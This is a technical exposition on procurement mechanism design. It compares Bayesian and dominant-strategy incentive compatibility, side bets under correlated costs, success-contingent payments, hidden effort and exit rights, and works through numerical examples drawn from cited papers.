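Bayesian incentive compatibility (BIC) requires honesty to be an agent's best choice on average, given that the others are honest:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[p_i(c_i, c_{-i}) - c_i\,x_i(c_i, c_{-i}) \,\big|\, c_i\big] \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}\big[p_i(b_i, c_{-i}) - c_i\,x_i(b_i, c_{-i}) \,\big|\, c_i\big]$$

for every agent $i$, true cost $c_i$ and alternative report $b_i$. The average runs over the other agents' true costs, as agent $i$ expects them to be when its own cost is $c_i$. Interim IR requires the left-hand side to be at least zero. "Interim" refers to the moment when an agent knows its own cost but not the others'.

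Ex-post incentive compatibility lies between BIC and DSIC. It requires honesty to be best for an agent whatever the others' true costs are, but only if the others report honestly. Goyal and Narayanan (2021) note in *Ex-post implementation with interdependent values* that this is the same as DSIC when each agent's cost depends only on its own information. The others then affect an agent's profit only through their reports, and any report they could send might be honest.

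So DSIC implies ex-post incentive compatibility, which implies BIC, and ex-post IR implies interim IR.

Suppose two suppliers have independent costs, uniform between 0 and 1. The buyer hires the one with the lower report and pays it the midpoint between its report and 1. Against a truthful rival, a supplier with cost $c$ that reports $b$ wins with probability $1-b$ and expects to earn $(1-b)\big(\frac{1+b}{2} - c\big)$, which is largest at $b = c$. The rule is therefore BIC, and it never pays a truthful winner less than its cost. It is not DSIC, because a supplier with cost 0.2 that learned its rival's cost was 0.8 could report just under 0.8 and receive almost 0.9 instead of 0.6.

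The buyer pays 2/3 on average, exactly what it pays under the second-lowest-price rule.

### When the stronger pair costs nothing

That equality is an instance of a general theorem. *Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation in the Independent Private Values Model* (Manelli and Vincent, 2010) proves that any Bayesian mechanism for auctioning a single object has a dominant-strategy counterpart with the same average chances of trade and the same average payments. *On the Equivalence of Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Implementation* (Gershkov, Goeree and colleagues, 2013) extends the result to any finite set of outcomes, assuming that agents are risk neutral and that each has one independent private number that enters its payoff linearly.

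The DSIC counterpart of a BIC rule may assign the work differently. Suppose each of two suppliers is equally likely to have a low or a high cost. A buyer gives each supplier the job with probability 1/2 if their reports agree and 1/4 if they differ. A supplier then wins with probability 3/8 on average whichever cost it reports, so a fixed payment makes the rule BIC. But if the rival reports a high cost, a supplier doubles its chance of getting the job by reporting a high cost instead of a low one, and no DSIC rule allows that. If the buyer instead gives each supplier the job with probability 3/8 whatever they report, the averages stay the same and a supplier can no longer raise its chance of getting the job by reporting a higher cost.

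Gershkov and colleagues find such a rule by minimising the average of the squared workloads while holding fixed each agent's average workload at each cost and the overall chance of each outcome. If an agent's workload rose with its reported cost for some set of rival reports, it would have to fall for another set, because the agent's average workload does not rise with its report. The buyer could then move the workloads closer together in both cases without changing the averages. This would lower the average of the squares, which contradicts the minimisation.

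The new mechanism preserves each agent's expected profit at each cost, the expected total surplus and the buyer's average payment. It is ex-post IR exactly when the old one was interim IR. If an agent with the highest possible cost did $W$ units of work on average for an average payment of $T$ under the old mechanism, the new one pays it $T/W$ for each unit. Interim IR means that $T/W$ covers its cost per unit. Agents with lower costs make at least as much profit for every set of rival reports.

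When suppliers' costs are independent, a buyer who cares only about averages therefore loses nothing by requiring DSIC and ex-post IR. For example, the virtual-cost mechanism, which minimizes the expected payment, meets both requirements.

A buyer with a hard budget cares about more than averages. In the earlier example, with a budget of 1.5 and two suppliers equally likely to have a cost of 1 or 2, the Bayesian rule stayed within the budget but caused losses when both costs were 2. Its DSIC counterpart assigns the same work but changes the payments.

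| Costs | Total payment, Bayesian rule | Total payment, DSIC and ex-post IR counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 and 2 | 1.5 | 2.0 |

The average is 1.5 in both columns. No supplier now loses money, but a quarter of the time the buyer needs 0.5 more than it has.

### More than one private number

Gershkov and colleagues also give an example in which their assumptions don't hold and the equivalence fails. In an auction of two units, a bidder has separate private values for the first and the second unit. Under interim IR, the best BIC mechanism raises 4.24 on average and the best DSIC mechanism raises 4.22. The loss is tiny, but it means that the proof can't be extended to this setting.

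Whitmeyer (2026), in *Wherefore BIC = DIC?*, found the exact boundary. Take a fixed list of possible types (the private information an agent may have) and a fixed list of results for the agent, and allow any number of agents, any menu of outcomes and any independent distributions. Every BIC mechanism then has a DSIC counterpart with the same expected profits and surplus if and only if an agent of type $t$ values result $r$ at

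$$M(t)\,f(r) + m(t) + g(r).$$

A single number, $M(t)$, must capture everything about the agent that affects its choices. One number is enough for a contractor whose bridge and road costs always change in proportion. If the two costs vary separately, the equivalence can fail with just three possible cost lists and three results. In Whitmeyer's counterexample, a BIC mechanism creates an expected surplus of 2/3, while no DSIC mechanism that gives the agents the same expected profits creates more than 5/9, even if it uses lotteries. With only two possible cost lists or two results, the equivalence always holds.

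Whitmeyer's condition is demanding because it covers every environment at once. When it fails, a particular buyer may still lose nothing.

*Multidimensional Monotonicity and Economic Applications* (2025) recounts that, under the one-number assumptions, any lottery has a deterministic counterpart with the same averages. But a buyer sometimes needs a lottery to get a DSIC counterpart, a result Whitmeyer credits to Yang and Yang.

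### Side bets when costs are correlated

Correlated costs make a much larger difference. Suppose a buyer needs one job done and two suppliers, A and B, each have a cost of 1 or 2 with equal probability. Their costs agree with probability 0.8, perhaps because both buy the same materials. The lower of the two costs averages 1.4.

The second-lowest-price rule pays 1 if both costs are 1 and 2 otherwise, or 1.6 on average. A buyer who knows that no other costs are possible can do slightly better by giving A the job when both report 2. B then wins only by reporting 1, so the buyer can pay it 1. This rule pays 1.5 on average, and no DSIC and ex-post IR rule pays less. If a supplier gets the job with probability $q$ when both costs are 2, it must earn at least $q$ when its cost is 1 and its rival's is 2, because it could claim a cost of 2 and earn that much. The two suppliers' values of $q$ add up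 to 1, and each of the two cases where their costs differ occurs a tenth of the time, so the rents average at least 0.1.

Jacques Crémer and Richard McLean showed in the 1980s how to remove these rents with side bets. Here the buyer runs the second-lowest-price auction and also requires each supplier to bet on its rival's report. Each supplier pays 4/15 (about 0.267) if its rival reports 1 and receives 1/15 (about 0.067) if its rival reports 2.

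A supplier with cost 1 expects its rival's cost to be 1 as well, so it loses 0.2 on the bet on average, which equals the rent it expects from the auction. A supplier with cost 2 expects its rival's cost to be 2 and breaks even on the bet. Neither supplier expects a profit or a loss overall, and the buyer pays 1.4.

| Costs of A and B | Probability | Second-lowest price | Cheapest DSIC and ex-post IR rule | With side bets |
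|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 0.47 |
| 1 and 2 | 0.1 | 2 | 2 | 1.80 |
| 2 and 1 | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 1.80 |
| 2 and 2 | 0.4 | 2 | 2 | 2.13 |
| Average | | 1.6 | 1.5 | 1.4 |

A supplier's bet depends only on its rival's report, so honesty is still a dominant strategy. But the buyer has given up ex-post IR, and an honest supplier loses 0.267 whenever its rival reports 1, which happens half the time. Requiring DSIC also lowers the designer's revenue in some other correlated settings. Gershkov and colleagues cite an example by Crémer and McLean in which a BIC mechanism takes the bidders' whole surplus and no DSIC mechanism can.

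The general result needs a full-rank condition. Roughly, an agent's beliefs about the others' costs when its own cost takes one value must not be a weighted combination of its beliefs when its cost takes other values. Even slight correlation is enough, but it requires very large bets. If the two suppliers' costs agreed with probability 0.51 instead of 0.8, each would have to pay 12.5 when its rival reported 1, for a job that never costs more than 2.

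The bets also have to match the true probabilities. If the buyer sets them for a probability of 0.8 and the true probability is 0.7, a supplier with cost 2 expects to lose 0.033 and has reason not to participate. If the true probability is 0.9, a supplier with cost 1 expects to lose 0.133.

### The argument over robustness

In 1987 Robert Wilson criticised trading rules that work only if the designer and the participants share precise beliefs, and called for rules free of such details. The halfway rule at the start of this section can fail in this way. If the rival's cost is actually uniform between 0.5 and 1, a supplier with cost 0.2 who knows this does best to report 0.5, for a profit of 0.55 instead of the 0.4 it would make by reporting truthfully. Under the second-lowest-price rule it would still report its true cost.

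Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris generalized this point in 2005 by asking which results a planner can achieve whatever the agents believe about one another. If an agent is certain of the others' costs, its average covers only that case, so BIC reduces to the ex-post inequality. A rule that has to work for all beliefs must therefore be ex-post incentive compatible, which for private costs means DSIC. This argument applies when the planner wants one definite outcome for each set of costs, or can set payments freely. They found that it can fail when the payments have to balance.

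A buyer or seller may want only a low bill or a high revenue, not one definite outcome, and could adapt the rules to what the agents believe. In 2007, Kim-Sau Chung and Jeffrey Ely studied a seller who has an estimate of how bidders' values are distributed but does not know what bidders believe about each other. The seller judges each mechanism by its average revenue under the least favourable beliefs. Under a regularity condition on the distribution, a dominant-strategy auction is the best choice.

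Tilman Börgers replied that a mechanism can be best in the worst case and still be a poor choice, because another may do at least as well for all beliefs and better for some. In a simple example, a buyer applies the second-lowest-price rule to three suppliers, A, B and C. The buyer also lets A and B bet 1 against each other on whether C will report a cost above 15, and takes 0.1 from each if both accept. Neither can influence the bet through its own report, and C has no stake in it, so all three still report honestly. The buyer never pays more than before, and it gains 0.2 whenever A and B disagree enough about C to bet.

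The loser of the bet may end up with a loss, so ex-post IR fails, and whether a supplier should accept the bet depends on its beliefs. Börgers's objection refutes the claim that worst-case reasoning justifies only dominant strategies. It doesn't show that a buyer who uses them loses much, because the gain in this example exists only if suppliers disagree and like to gamble.

*Strategically Simple Mechanisms* (2018) proposes a compromise: mechanisms in which agents may need beliefs about the others' preferences but never about the others' beliefs. In one such mechanism, a seller names a price and a buyer accepts or refuses. The buyer has a dominant strategy, and the seller needs only a belief about the buyer's value. If cost and value are both uniform between 0 and 1 and the seller knows this, the expected gain from trade is 1/8, the same as with the best fixed price. To set that fixed price,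 an organiser would have to know the distributions, whereas here only the seller needs to.

### A middle requirement for correlated sellers

Minooei and Swamy, in *Near-Optimal and Robust Mechanism Design for Covering Problems with Correlated Players*, seek to minimize a buyer's expected payment for getting a job done when the sellers' costs are correlated. They require ex-post IR and support-based incentive compatibility. Under the latter, truthful reporting must be best for a seller, whatever its own cost, against every combination of rival costs that has positive probability. DSIC would also require this against combinations that have zero probability. The mechanism still meets both of their requirements if the buyer has the probabilities wrong, as long as the buyer has not overlooked a possible combination of costs.

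This is enough to rule out side bets that cause losses, and it makes the best mechanism easier to compute. The requirements are linear inequalities in the allocation probabilities and expected payments for each listed set of costs, so the buyer can solve a linear program. Minooei and Swamy show that any method for finding the least-cost allocation can be used to solve this program when each seller's costs add up across tasks. For a single job, the result is optimal. If finding the least cost is too hard and each seller has one private number, certain fast approximate methods still work, and the expected payment is within the method's approximation factor of the minimum. For vertex covers, for example, the buyer pays at most twice the minimum. Honesty is then best only in expectation, but no honest seller loses money in any draw.

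When each seller has one private number, the paper also achieves full DSIC (in expectation) with the same guarantees, but the computing time grows exponentially with the number of sellers. Its authors suspect that DSIC sometimes forces the buyer to pay more than the middle notion does, but they leave the question open.

Selling goods is easier than buying a job that must get done. A seller who gets an unexpected report can leave all the other bidders with nothing. The seller can also ignore all but the few highest bidders and still keep a constant fraction of the best revenue, whereas the buyer can't safely ignore anyone. Suppose A and B each have a cost of 0 or 100, and C's cost is always 101. In 99% of cases exactly one of A and B has a cost of 0, with each equally likely to be the one, and in the other 1% both have a cost of 100.

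If the buyer ignores C because C is the most expensive seller, it has to hire A or B when both report 100. If it hires A, it must pay A 100 whenever A's cost is 0 and B's is 100, because A could have claimed 100 and still got the job. A lottery between A and B gives the same total, and the expected payment is at least 50.5.

With C available, the buyer can hire A or B only if one of them reports a cost of 0, and otherwise give the job to C for 101. Neither A nor B can get the job by claiming a cost of 100, so a seller with a cost of 0 can be paid 0. The buyer pays 1.01 on average, a fiftieth as much. The rule is fully DSIC and ex-post IR. C does the job in 1% of cases, at a cost 1 higher than necessary. As the chance that both A and B are expensive shrinks, the ratio between the two bills grows without limit.

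### Costs that depend on what others know

So far each agent has known its own cost. Suppose instead that two contractors each survey part of a site, and each one's cost is twice its own survey result plus the other's result. If A finds 4 and B finds 5, the job would cost A 13 and B 14.

The buyer can ask both contractors for their survey results, hire the one with the lower result and pay it three times the other's result. This payment equals what the winner's cost would have been if its own result had been just low enough to win. A receives 15 and makes a profit of 2. If both contractors report honestly, each wins exactly when it would make a profit, so the rule meets both ex-post requirements.

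It is not DSIC, because B's report now carries information about A's own cost. If B's true result is 8 but it reports 5, the job costs A 16, and A loses 1 by reporting honestly. A would have done better to report 6 and not get the job. With private costs, a rival's lie can take work away from an honest agent but can't cause it a loss.

The equivalent rule for selling goods is the generalised VCG mechanism. Chung and Ely (2019), in *Efficient and Dominance Solvable Auctions with Interdependent Valuations*, point out that it has many other ex-post equilibria, most of them inefficient, so bidders will be honest only if they expect each other to be. They show that two bidders can reach the efficient equilibrium by repeatedly discarding dominated strategies, if each bidder's own information affects the difference between the two values in the right direction. With three or more bidders, in a symmetric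 linear model, a bidder's own information must count for more than everyone else's combined. A procurement version of the contractors' example with four firms would fail this condition, because each firm's own survey has weight 2 and the other three together have weight 3.

Ex-post requirements can still leave revenue unchanged in such settings. Suppose an object is worth the highest of the bidders' private estimates to whoever gets it. A seller who must sell can post a price equal to the expected highest estimate among all bidders but one, and choose a buyer at random. Every bidder expects to at least break even, but the winner sometimes pays more than the object is worth. Goyal and Narayanan show that an ex-post incentive compatible and ex-post IR mechanism raises the same expected revenue. It also picks the winner at random, but the winner pays the highest estimate among the other bidders,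 which is never more than the object is worth.

In other cases the stronger requirement causes a small loss. Gershkov and colleagues consider an object that is worth a bidder's own signal plus twice its rival's, where each signal is 1 or 10 with equal probability. Giving the object to the bidder with the lower signal would yield an average value of 18.75, but no incentive compatible mechanism can do that. The best BIC mechanism yields 16.875 and the best ex-post one 16.5.

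The ex-post requirements sometimes rule out trade altogether. *Interdependent Bilateral Trade* (Dobzinski, Eden and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which only the seller has a signal, which is uniform between 0 and 1. With one choice of the example's parameters, a good with signal $s$ is worth $s + 0.1$ to the seller and $10s$ to the buyer. At a signal of 0, the good is worth nothing to the buyer and 0.1 to the seller, so ex-post IR forbids both trade and payment. If the pair traded at any higher signal, the seller would have to receive at least what the good is worth to it at that signal. A seller with a signal of 0 could then claim the higher signal and make a profit. The mechanism can prevent this only by never allowing trade.

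Under BIC and interim IR, a posted price of 1.1 is enough for the pair to always trade, with an average gain of 4.4. The seller always accepts, so the buyer learns nothing from the acceptance and expects the good to be worth 5 on average. The buyer loses money whenever the signal is below 0.11, about one time in nine.

The weaker requirements do not always make trade possible. If each trader's value is its own signal plus twice the other's, and both signals are uniform between 0 and 1, no posted price leads to a trade. The buyer accepts a price only if its signal is high, so its acceptance raises the seller's estimate of the good's value, and the seller accepts only if its signal is low, so its acceptance lowers the buyer's estimate. Dobzinski and colleagues prove that when the buyer knows its own value fully and the seller knows its own only in part, there are cases in which no BIC and interim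 IR mechanism guarantees any constant fraction of the best total value. If the seller is the fully informed trader, a mechanism can guarantee a fraction roughly proportional to how much of the buyer's value depends on the buyer's own signal.

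## Uncertain costs, failed work and hidden effort

Up to now, agents have always finished their work, and honest reports have always been enough to determine what it would cost. In practice, a contractor may learn its cost only after it starts digging, and some work fails. "Ex post" can then refer to any of three moments:

- **After the reports**, an agent knows what everyone has reported but not how any lottery in the mechanism will turn out.
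- **After the allocation**, it also knows its tasks and its terms of payment, but not how the work will go.
- **After the work**, it knows its actual cost and whether it succeeded.

Paying per unit of work, as in the section on lotteries, extends ex-post IR from the first moment to the second, but extending it to the third is harder.

Suppose supplier A's cost is 8 with probability 3/4 and 16 with probability 1/4, for an average of 10. B's cost is 14 and C's is 20, both for certain. Under the second-lowest-price rule, A reports 10, wins and receives 14. If A cares only about its average profit, it is in the same position as a supplier whose cost is exactly 10, so reporting 10 is still a dominant strategy. A earns 6 with probability 3/4 and loses 2 with probability 1/4. Ex-post IR holds right after the allocation, when A expects a profit of 4, but fails once the work is done, because A may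 have lost 2.

A fixed price prevents the loss only if it is at least 16. The buyer could instead ask each supplier for its highest possible cost and hire the one that reports the lowest. B would then win and receive 16, although A's average cost is 10. A could also gain by falsely claiming that its cost never exceeds 13, because it would then win at a price of 14 and expect to earn 4.

Farhadi and colleagues study a buyer who needs a task done by a deadline and hires providers of uncertain speed. The buyer hires another provider only when the chance that the current ones will finish in time drops below a threshold, so a provider doesn't know whether it will get any work. The auction sets the price of each hire so that a provider expects no loss when it joins and has no regrets afterwards. Paying only the first provider to finish would not meet these conditions, because the others would have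 worked for nothing. The pricing rule has the lowest cost of any truthful rule, and a simplified version of the auction needs 99% less computation and keeps at least 99% of the buyer's gain.

### Payments that depend on success

In *Fault tolerant mechanism design*, Porter, Ronen and colleagues (2008) consider agents who each privately know the cost $c$ of attempting a task and the chance $p$ of completing it. The buyer gets a value $V$ only if the task succeeds, but the agent bears its cost either way. The efficient choice is the agent with the highest expected surplus, $pV - c$.

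Suppose a task is worth 210 to a buyer. Firm A has a cost of 60 and succeeds with probability 0.9, so its expected surplus is 129. Firm B has a cost of 100 and never fails, so its surplus is 110. The buyer should hire A.

Standard VCG payments no longer produce honest reports. They pay A the buyer's expected value at A's reported chance of success, minus the 110 available without A. A receives 189 − 110 = 79 if it is honest, for a profit of 19, but it can raise its payment to 100 and its profit to 40 by claiming that it never fails. A firm with a cost of 30 and a success rate of one half could make the same claim, take the job from A and make a profit of 51. The VCG proof requires that the buyer's value depend only on who gets the job, but here it also depends on that agent's true chance of success.

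Porter and colleagues replace the reported chance with the actual result. The winner's payment is

$$V\mu - H,$$

where $\mu$ is 1 if the task succeeds and 0 if it fails, and $H$ is the highest surplus available without the winner, or zero if that is negative. An agent that takes the job earns $pV - c - H$ on average. Its report does not affect $H$, so it wants the job exactly when its true surplus is above $H$, and it gets the job in those cases by reporting honestly. Honesty is therefore a dominant strategy for an agent that cares only about average profit.

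| Result | Probability | A receives | A's profit | Buyer's gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 0.9 | 100 | 40 | 110 |
| Failure | 0.1 | −110 | −170 | 110 |
| Average | | 79 | 19 | 110 |

The less reliable firm would now lose 54 on average if it claimed certain success and won.

The buyer gains 110 whatever happens, and A bears all the risk. After the allocation, an honest agent's expected profit is never negative, whatever the others report, but this is an average over the agent's own successes and failures. After the work, A may have spent 60 and also owe a fine of 110.

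No other payments can keep this allocation and remove the losses at a reasonable price. A firm with a chance $p$ of success wins when its cost is below $pV - H$, so at that cost it must earn the same from winning as from losing. This holds for every $p$ only if success pays $V$ more than failure. If a losing firm receives $k$, the winner must then receive $k - H$ after a failure. This must cover the cost of any firm that might win, which can be as high as $V - H$, so $k$ must be at least $V$. In the example, the buyer would have to add 210 to each firm's payment, including the losing firm's. Porter and colleagues considered adding a constant to the payments and rejected it as unacceptably expensive.

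### When one agent's failure affects another

If tasks are independent and their values add up, the same payments work for each task separately, but linked tasks are harder. Suppose a parcel can travel over two links in a row, each of which costs 1 to use and works half the time, or over a direct link that costs 1 and works a tenth of the time. Delivery is worth 20. One owner has the direct link and the first link of the two-link route, and another owner has the second link.

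In an example by Porter and colleagues, the second owner receives 18 if the parcel arrives and pays 2 if it doesn't. It makes 17 on a delivery, loses 3 if its own link fails and loses 2 if the parcel never reaches it, for an average profit of 2.5. But if the first link never works and its owner claims it works half the time, the second owner loses 2 every time and would have done better to report that its own link was useless.

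Honesty is then an agent's best choice only if the others are also honest, which is the ex-post incentive compatibility described in the last section. Porter and colleagues proved that when tasks are linked and the buyer's value depends on combinations of them, no efficient mechanism can be both DSIC and individually rational, even if these properties only have to hold on average.

A buyer who can observe actual costs after the work can nearly eliminate the losses by reimbursing those costs and giving every agent a small share of the realised surplus. With a 1% share, firm A in the earlier example would receive 61.50 after a success and 59.40 after a failure, so it could lose at most 0.60. The buyer keeps almost the whole surplus, but honesty is again best only if the other agents are honest.

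### When the buyer's judgement of success is unreliable

Payments for success require someone to decide whether the work succeeded. In *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (Chen, Xin and colleagues, 2026), providers bid to answer a user's query with their models, and an automatic evaluator, which can make mistakes, accepts or rejects the answer. Each provider reports its cost $c$ and its predicted chance of acceptance $g$. The provider with the highest score $Vg - c$ wins if that score is positive. It receives $V - H$ if the evaluator accepts its answer and pays $H$ if not, where $H$ is the larger of the runner-up's score and zero.

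Reporting the true value of $Vg - c$ is a dominant strategy if seeing rivals' bids would not change a provider's estimate of its own chance of acceptance. If seeing them could change that estimate by up to $\delta$, a false report gains at most $V\delta$ on average.

Individual rationality holds only under the providers' own beliefs. Suppose an answer is worth 20 and costs a provider 12, and the runner-up's score is 4. A provider that expects the evaluator to accept 90% of its answers expects to earn 18 − 4 − 12 = 2 per query. If the evaluator accepts only 60%, the provider loses 4 per query on average. These losses add up until the provider corrects its belief, whereas an honest agent in the mechanism of Porter and colleagues may lose on one job but breaks even or better over many.

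The buyer can also lose money if the evaluator is too lenient. The paper proves that the buyer expects no loss if the evaluator is strict enough on average or if the runner-up's expected score is large enough to offset the errors. Its bound on the surplus lost to bad predictions and bad evaluation is proportional to the size of the errors, but it is loose. In the paper's simulation, an answer is worth 20 and the best provider creates a surplus of 5.25. If both errors have a typical size of 0.3 on the paper's scale of model ability, the bound is 6, which exceeds the entire surplus.

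In tests with eleven older models, including GPT-4 and Claude 2, the auction had a higher average quality over a shared range of costs than five centralised routers on all six sets of questions. It scored 0.673 to 0.656 on school mathematics, but the margin was much smaller on a test of common sense, at 0.8968 to 0.8965. The simulated providers always reported their predictions honestly, so these tests measure how well the auction routes queries, not whether real companies would report honestly.

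### Learning quality while buying

Sometimes the agents can't predict their quality either, and the buyer has to learn it from experience. In *Contextual Procurement Auctions with Bandit Learning* (Chen, Feng and Zhao, 2026), a platform buys from at most one producer in each of $T$ rounds. Producers know their costs, which lie between 0 and 1, and report them once at the start. The platform estimates how much value each producer creates in each kind of situation.

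Suppose two producers' work is estimated to be worth 0.9 and 0.7, and their costs are 0.3 and 0.4. The first producer has the higher estimated surplus, 0.6 against 0.3, and would still be chosen at any cost up to 0.6, so it receives 0.6. If its work turns out to be worth 0.5, the platform loses 0.1 while the producer still makes 0.3, so the platform, as the buyer, bears the risk of poor quality.

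If the platform kept updating its estimates, a producer's report would affect how often the platform chose it, and therefore what the platform learned about it and later paid it. The paper's explore-then-commit mechanism avoids this. For a fixed number of rounds, the platform picks producers without looking at their reports and pays 1 each time. It then freezes its estimates and uses threshold payments. The mechanism is DSIC and, because producers know their costs, ex-post IR, so no honest producer loses money even after the work is done.

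The drawback is that the platform stops learning. Its loss relative to a buyer who knew every producer's value and cost grows roughly as $T^{2/3}$. A standard learning rule that always picks the producer with the best optimistic estimate would reduce this to about $\sqrt T$ if producers reported honestly, but it doesn't guarantee that they will.

A second mechanism freezes only the estimates behind the payments and keeps learning whom to choose. Its loss grows as $\sqrt T$. If the best choice in each situation has a clear enough lead, the average gain per round from lying shrinks roughly as $T^{-1/4}$. The mechanism may use its newer estimates to select a producer whose frozen price is below its cost, so ex-post IR no longer holds exactly. Chen and colleagues proved that any mechanism that freezes payments in this way and whose loss grows only as $\sqrt T$ must leave a total gain from lying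 of order $T^{3/4}$.

They simulated three producers and three kinds of situation:

| Rounds | Loss, explore-then-commit | Loss, frozen payments, honest reports | Loss, frozen payments, strategic reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 712 | 370 | 805 |
| 1,000,000 | 5,235 | 528 | 531 |

With 50,000 rounds, the advantage of continued learning disappears when producers report strategically, although the estimate of 805 has a standard error of 324. With a million rounds, strategic reporting hardly matters.

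### Hidden effort

An agent may also fail because it doesn't try. The payments designed by Porter and colleagues already discourage this for independent tasks. If firm A works, its expected payment rises by 0.9 × 210 = 189, while its cost is 60. But these payments rely on fines for failure, which many buyers can't collect.

*Matching Tasks to Agents* (Bollini, Castiglioni and Marchesi, 2026) studies a buyer who can pay only for success and cannot see whether an agent worked. Each agent privately knows its cost $c$ and its chance of success $p$. An agent works only if the payment for success is at least $c/p$, which the paper calls its critical value. Its incentives depend only on this ratio, so the theory for one private cost applies with the critical value in place of the cost. In particular, an agent's chance of getting the task cannot rise as its critical value rises.

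This rules out the efficient allocation in some cases. Firm A, with a cost of 60 and a success rate of 0.9, has a critical value of 66.67. The firm with a cost of 30 and a success rate of 0.5 creates far less surplus but has a lower critical value, 60. Any payment that is enough for A also attracts the less reliable firm, and without fines the buyer can't tell them apart.

For a single task, Bollini and colleagues find the Bayesian incentive compatible and individually rational mechanism with the highest expected profit. They assume that agents' types are independent and come from known finite lists. The buyer computes a score for each agent from its critical value, chance of success and information rent, with ironing where necessary, and gives the task to the agent with the highest positive score.

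The same allocation also has DSIC payments. If the winner succeeds, it receives its critical value, the highest value it could have reported and still won. The buyer's expected profit is the same, so it gains nothing by weakening DSIC to Bayesian truthfulness. Individual rationality holds after the allocation, since an honest winner expects no loss from working. An agent that works and fails still bears its cost, but it never owes a fine.

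Private information can still cost the buyer most of its profit. With $N$ agents who each have $K$ possible types, the buyer keeps at least $1/(NK)$ of the profit it would make if it knew the types. In some cases it keeps at most $8/(NK)$, which is 8% for ten agents with ten types each.

With several tasks, an agent has a critical value for each one, and a best mechanism may not exist. In one example, the buyer can discourage an agent from misreporting by offering it, with a tiny probability, a second task for a huge payment. If the probability is 1 in 10,000, the payment is about 1,500 for a task worth 1. Making the offer rarer and the payment larger always raises profit a little, so no mechanism is best. For a fixed number of agents, the paper gives a method that comes within any chosen percentage of the profit limit, but it guarantees only Bayesian truthfulness.

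### The right to walk away

Bankruptcy law and some contracts let a firm leave a project once it has learned the cost, which in effect imposes ex-post individual rationality. This protects the firm but also changes what it will report.

Suppose supplier A, whose cost is 8 with probability 3/4 and 16 otherwise, can abandon the job without penalty after learning its cost. Any price above 8 gives it an expected profit, so its best report in the second-lowest-price auction is 8 instead of its expected cost of 10. Under the same terms, supplier D, whose cost is 8 with probability 1/10 and 16 otherwise, also does best to report 8. Their reports don't distinguish them, and if D wins at a price of 8, the job stays undone nine times out of ten.

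*The Effect of Exit Rights on Cost-based Procurement Contracts* (Andrade, Castro-Pires and Moreira, 2023) analyses a public agency that must get a project finished. The firm has a private forecast when it signs the contract, then learns whether the project is cheap or expensive and decides whether to stay. If it stays, it can make an effort to reduce the cost. The agency sees only the final cost.

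If a firm can leave at no cost, the agency does best to offer every firm the same contract, whatever its forecast. The contract refunds the final cost and adds a bonus that shrinks as that cost rises. The agency would like to give firms with good forecasts weaker incentives to save money when the project turns out to be expensive, because that reduces their rents if it turns out to be cheap. But firms report their forecasts honestly only if those with good forecasts get incentives at least as strong as the others', so the agency can do no better than a single contract. This still holds if leaving is slightly costly. If leaving is costly enough, and the distribution of forecasts meets a certain condition, the agency should offer different contracts for different forecasts.

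If an agency underestimates how easily firms can leave a project, every firm will claim the best possible forecast and leave if the project turns out to be expensive. The agency's cost forecasts will then be too low. Andrade and colleagues suggest this as one explanation for cost overruns, which Bent Flyvbjerg and others found in 86% of 258 large transport projects.

Competition solves the problem only if firms can't leave their contracts. If enough firms are bound, the agency can learn their forecasts at almost no extra expense by paying less to a firm that promised a low cost and then had a high one. If firms can leave for free, this punishment doesn't work. To choose the firm with the best forecast, the agency would then have to pay even the losing firms not to exaggerate, and its total bill would grow without limit as more firms took part.
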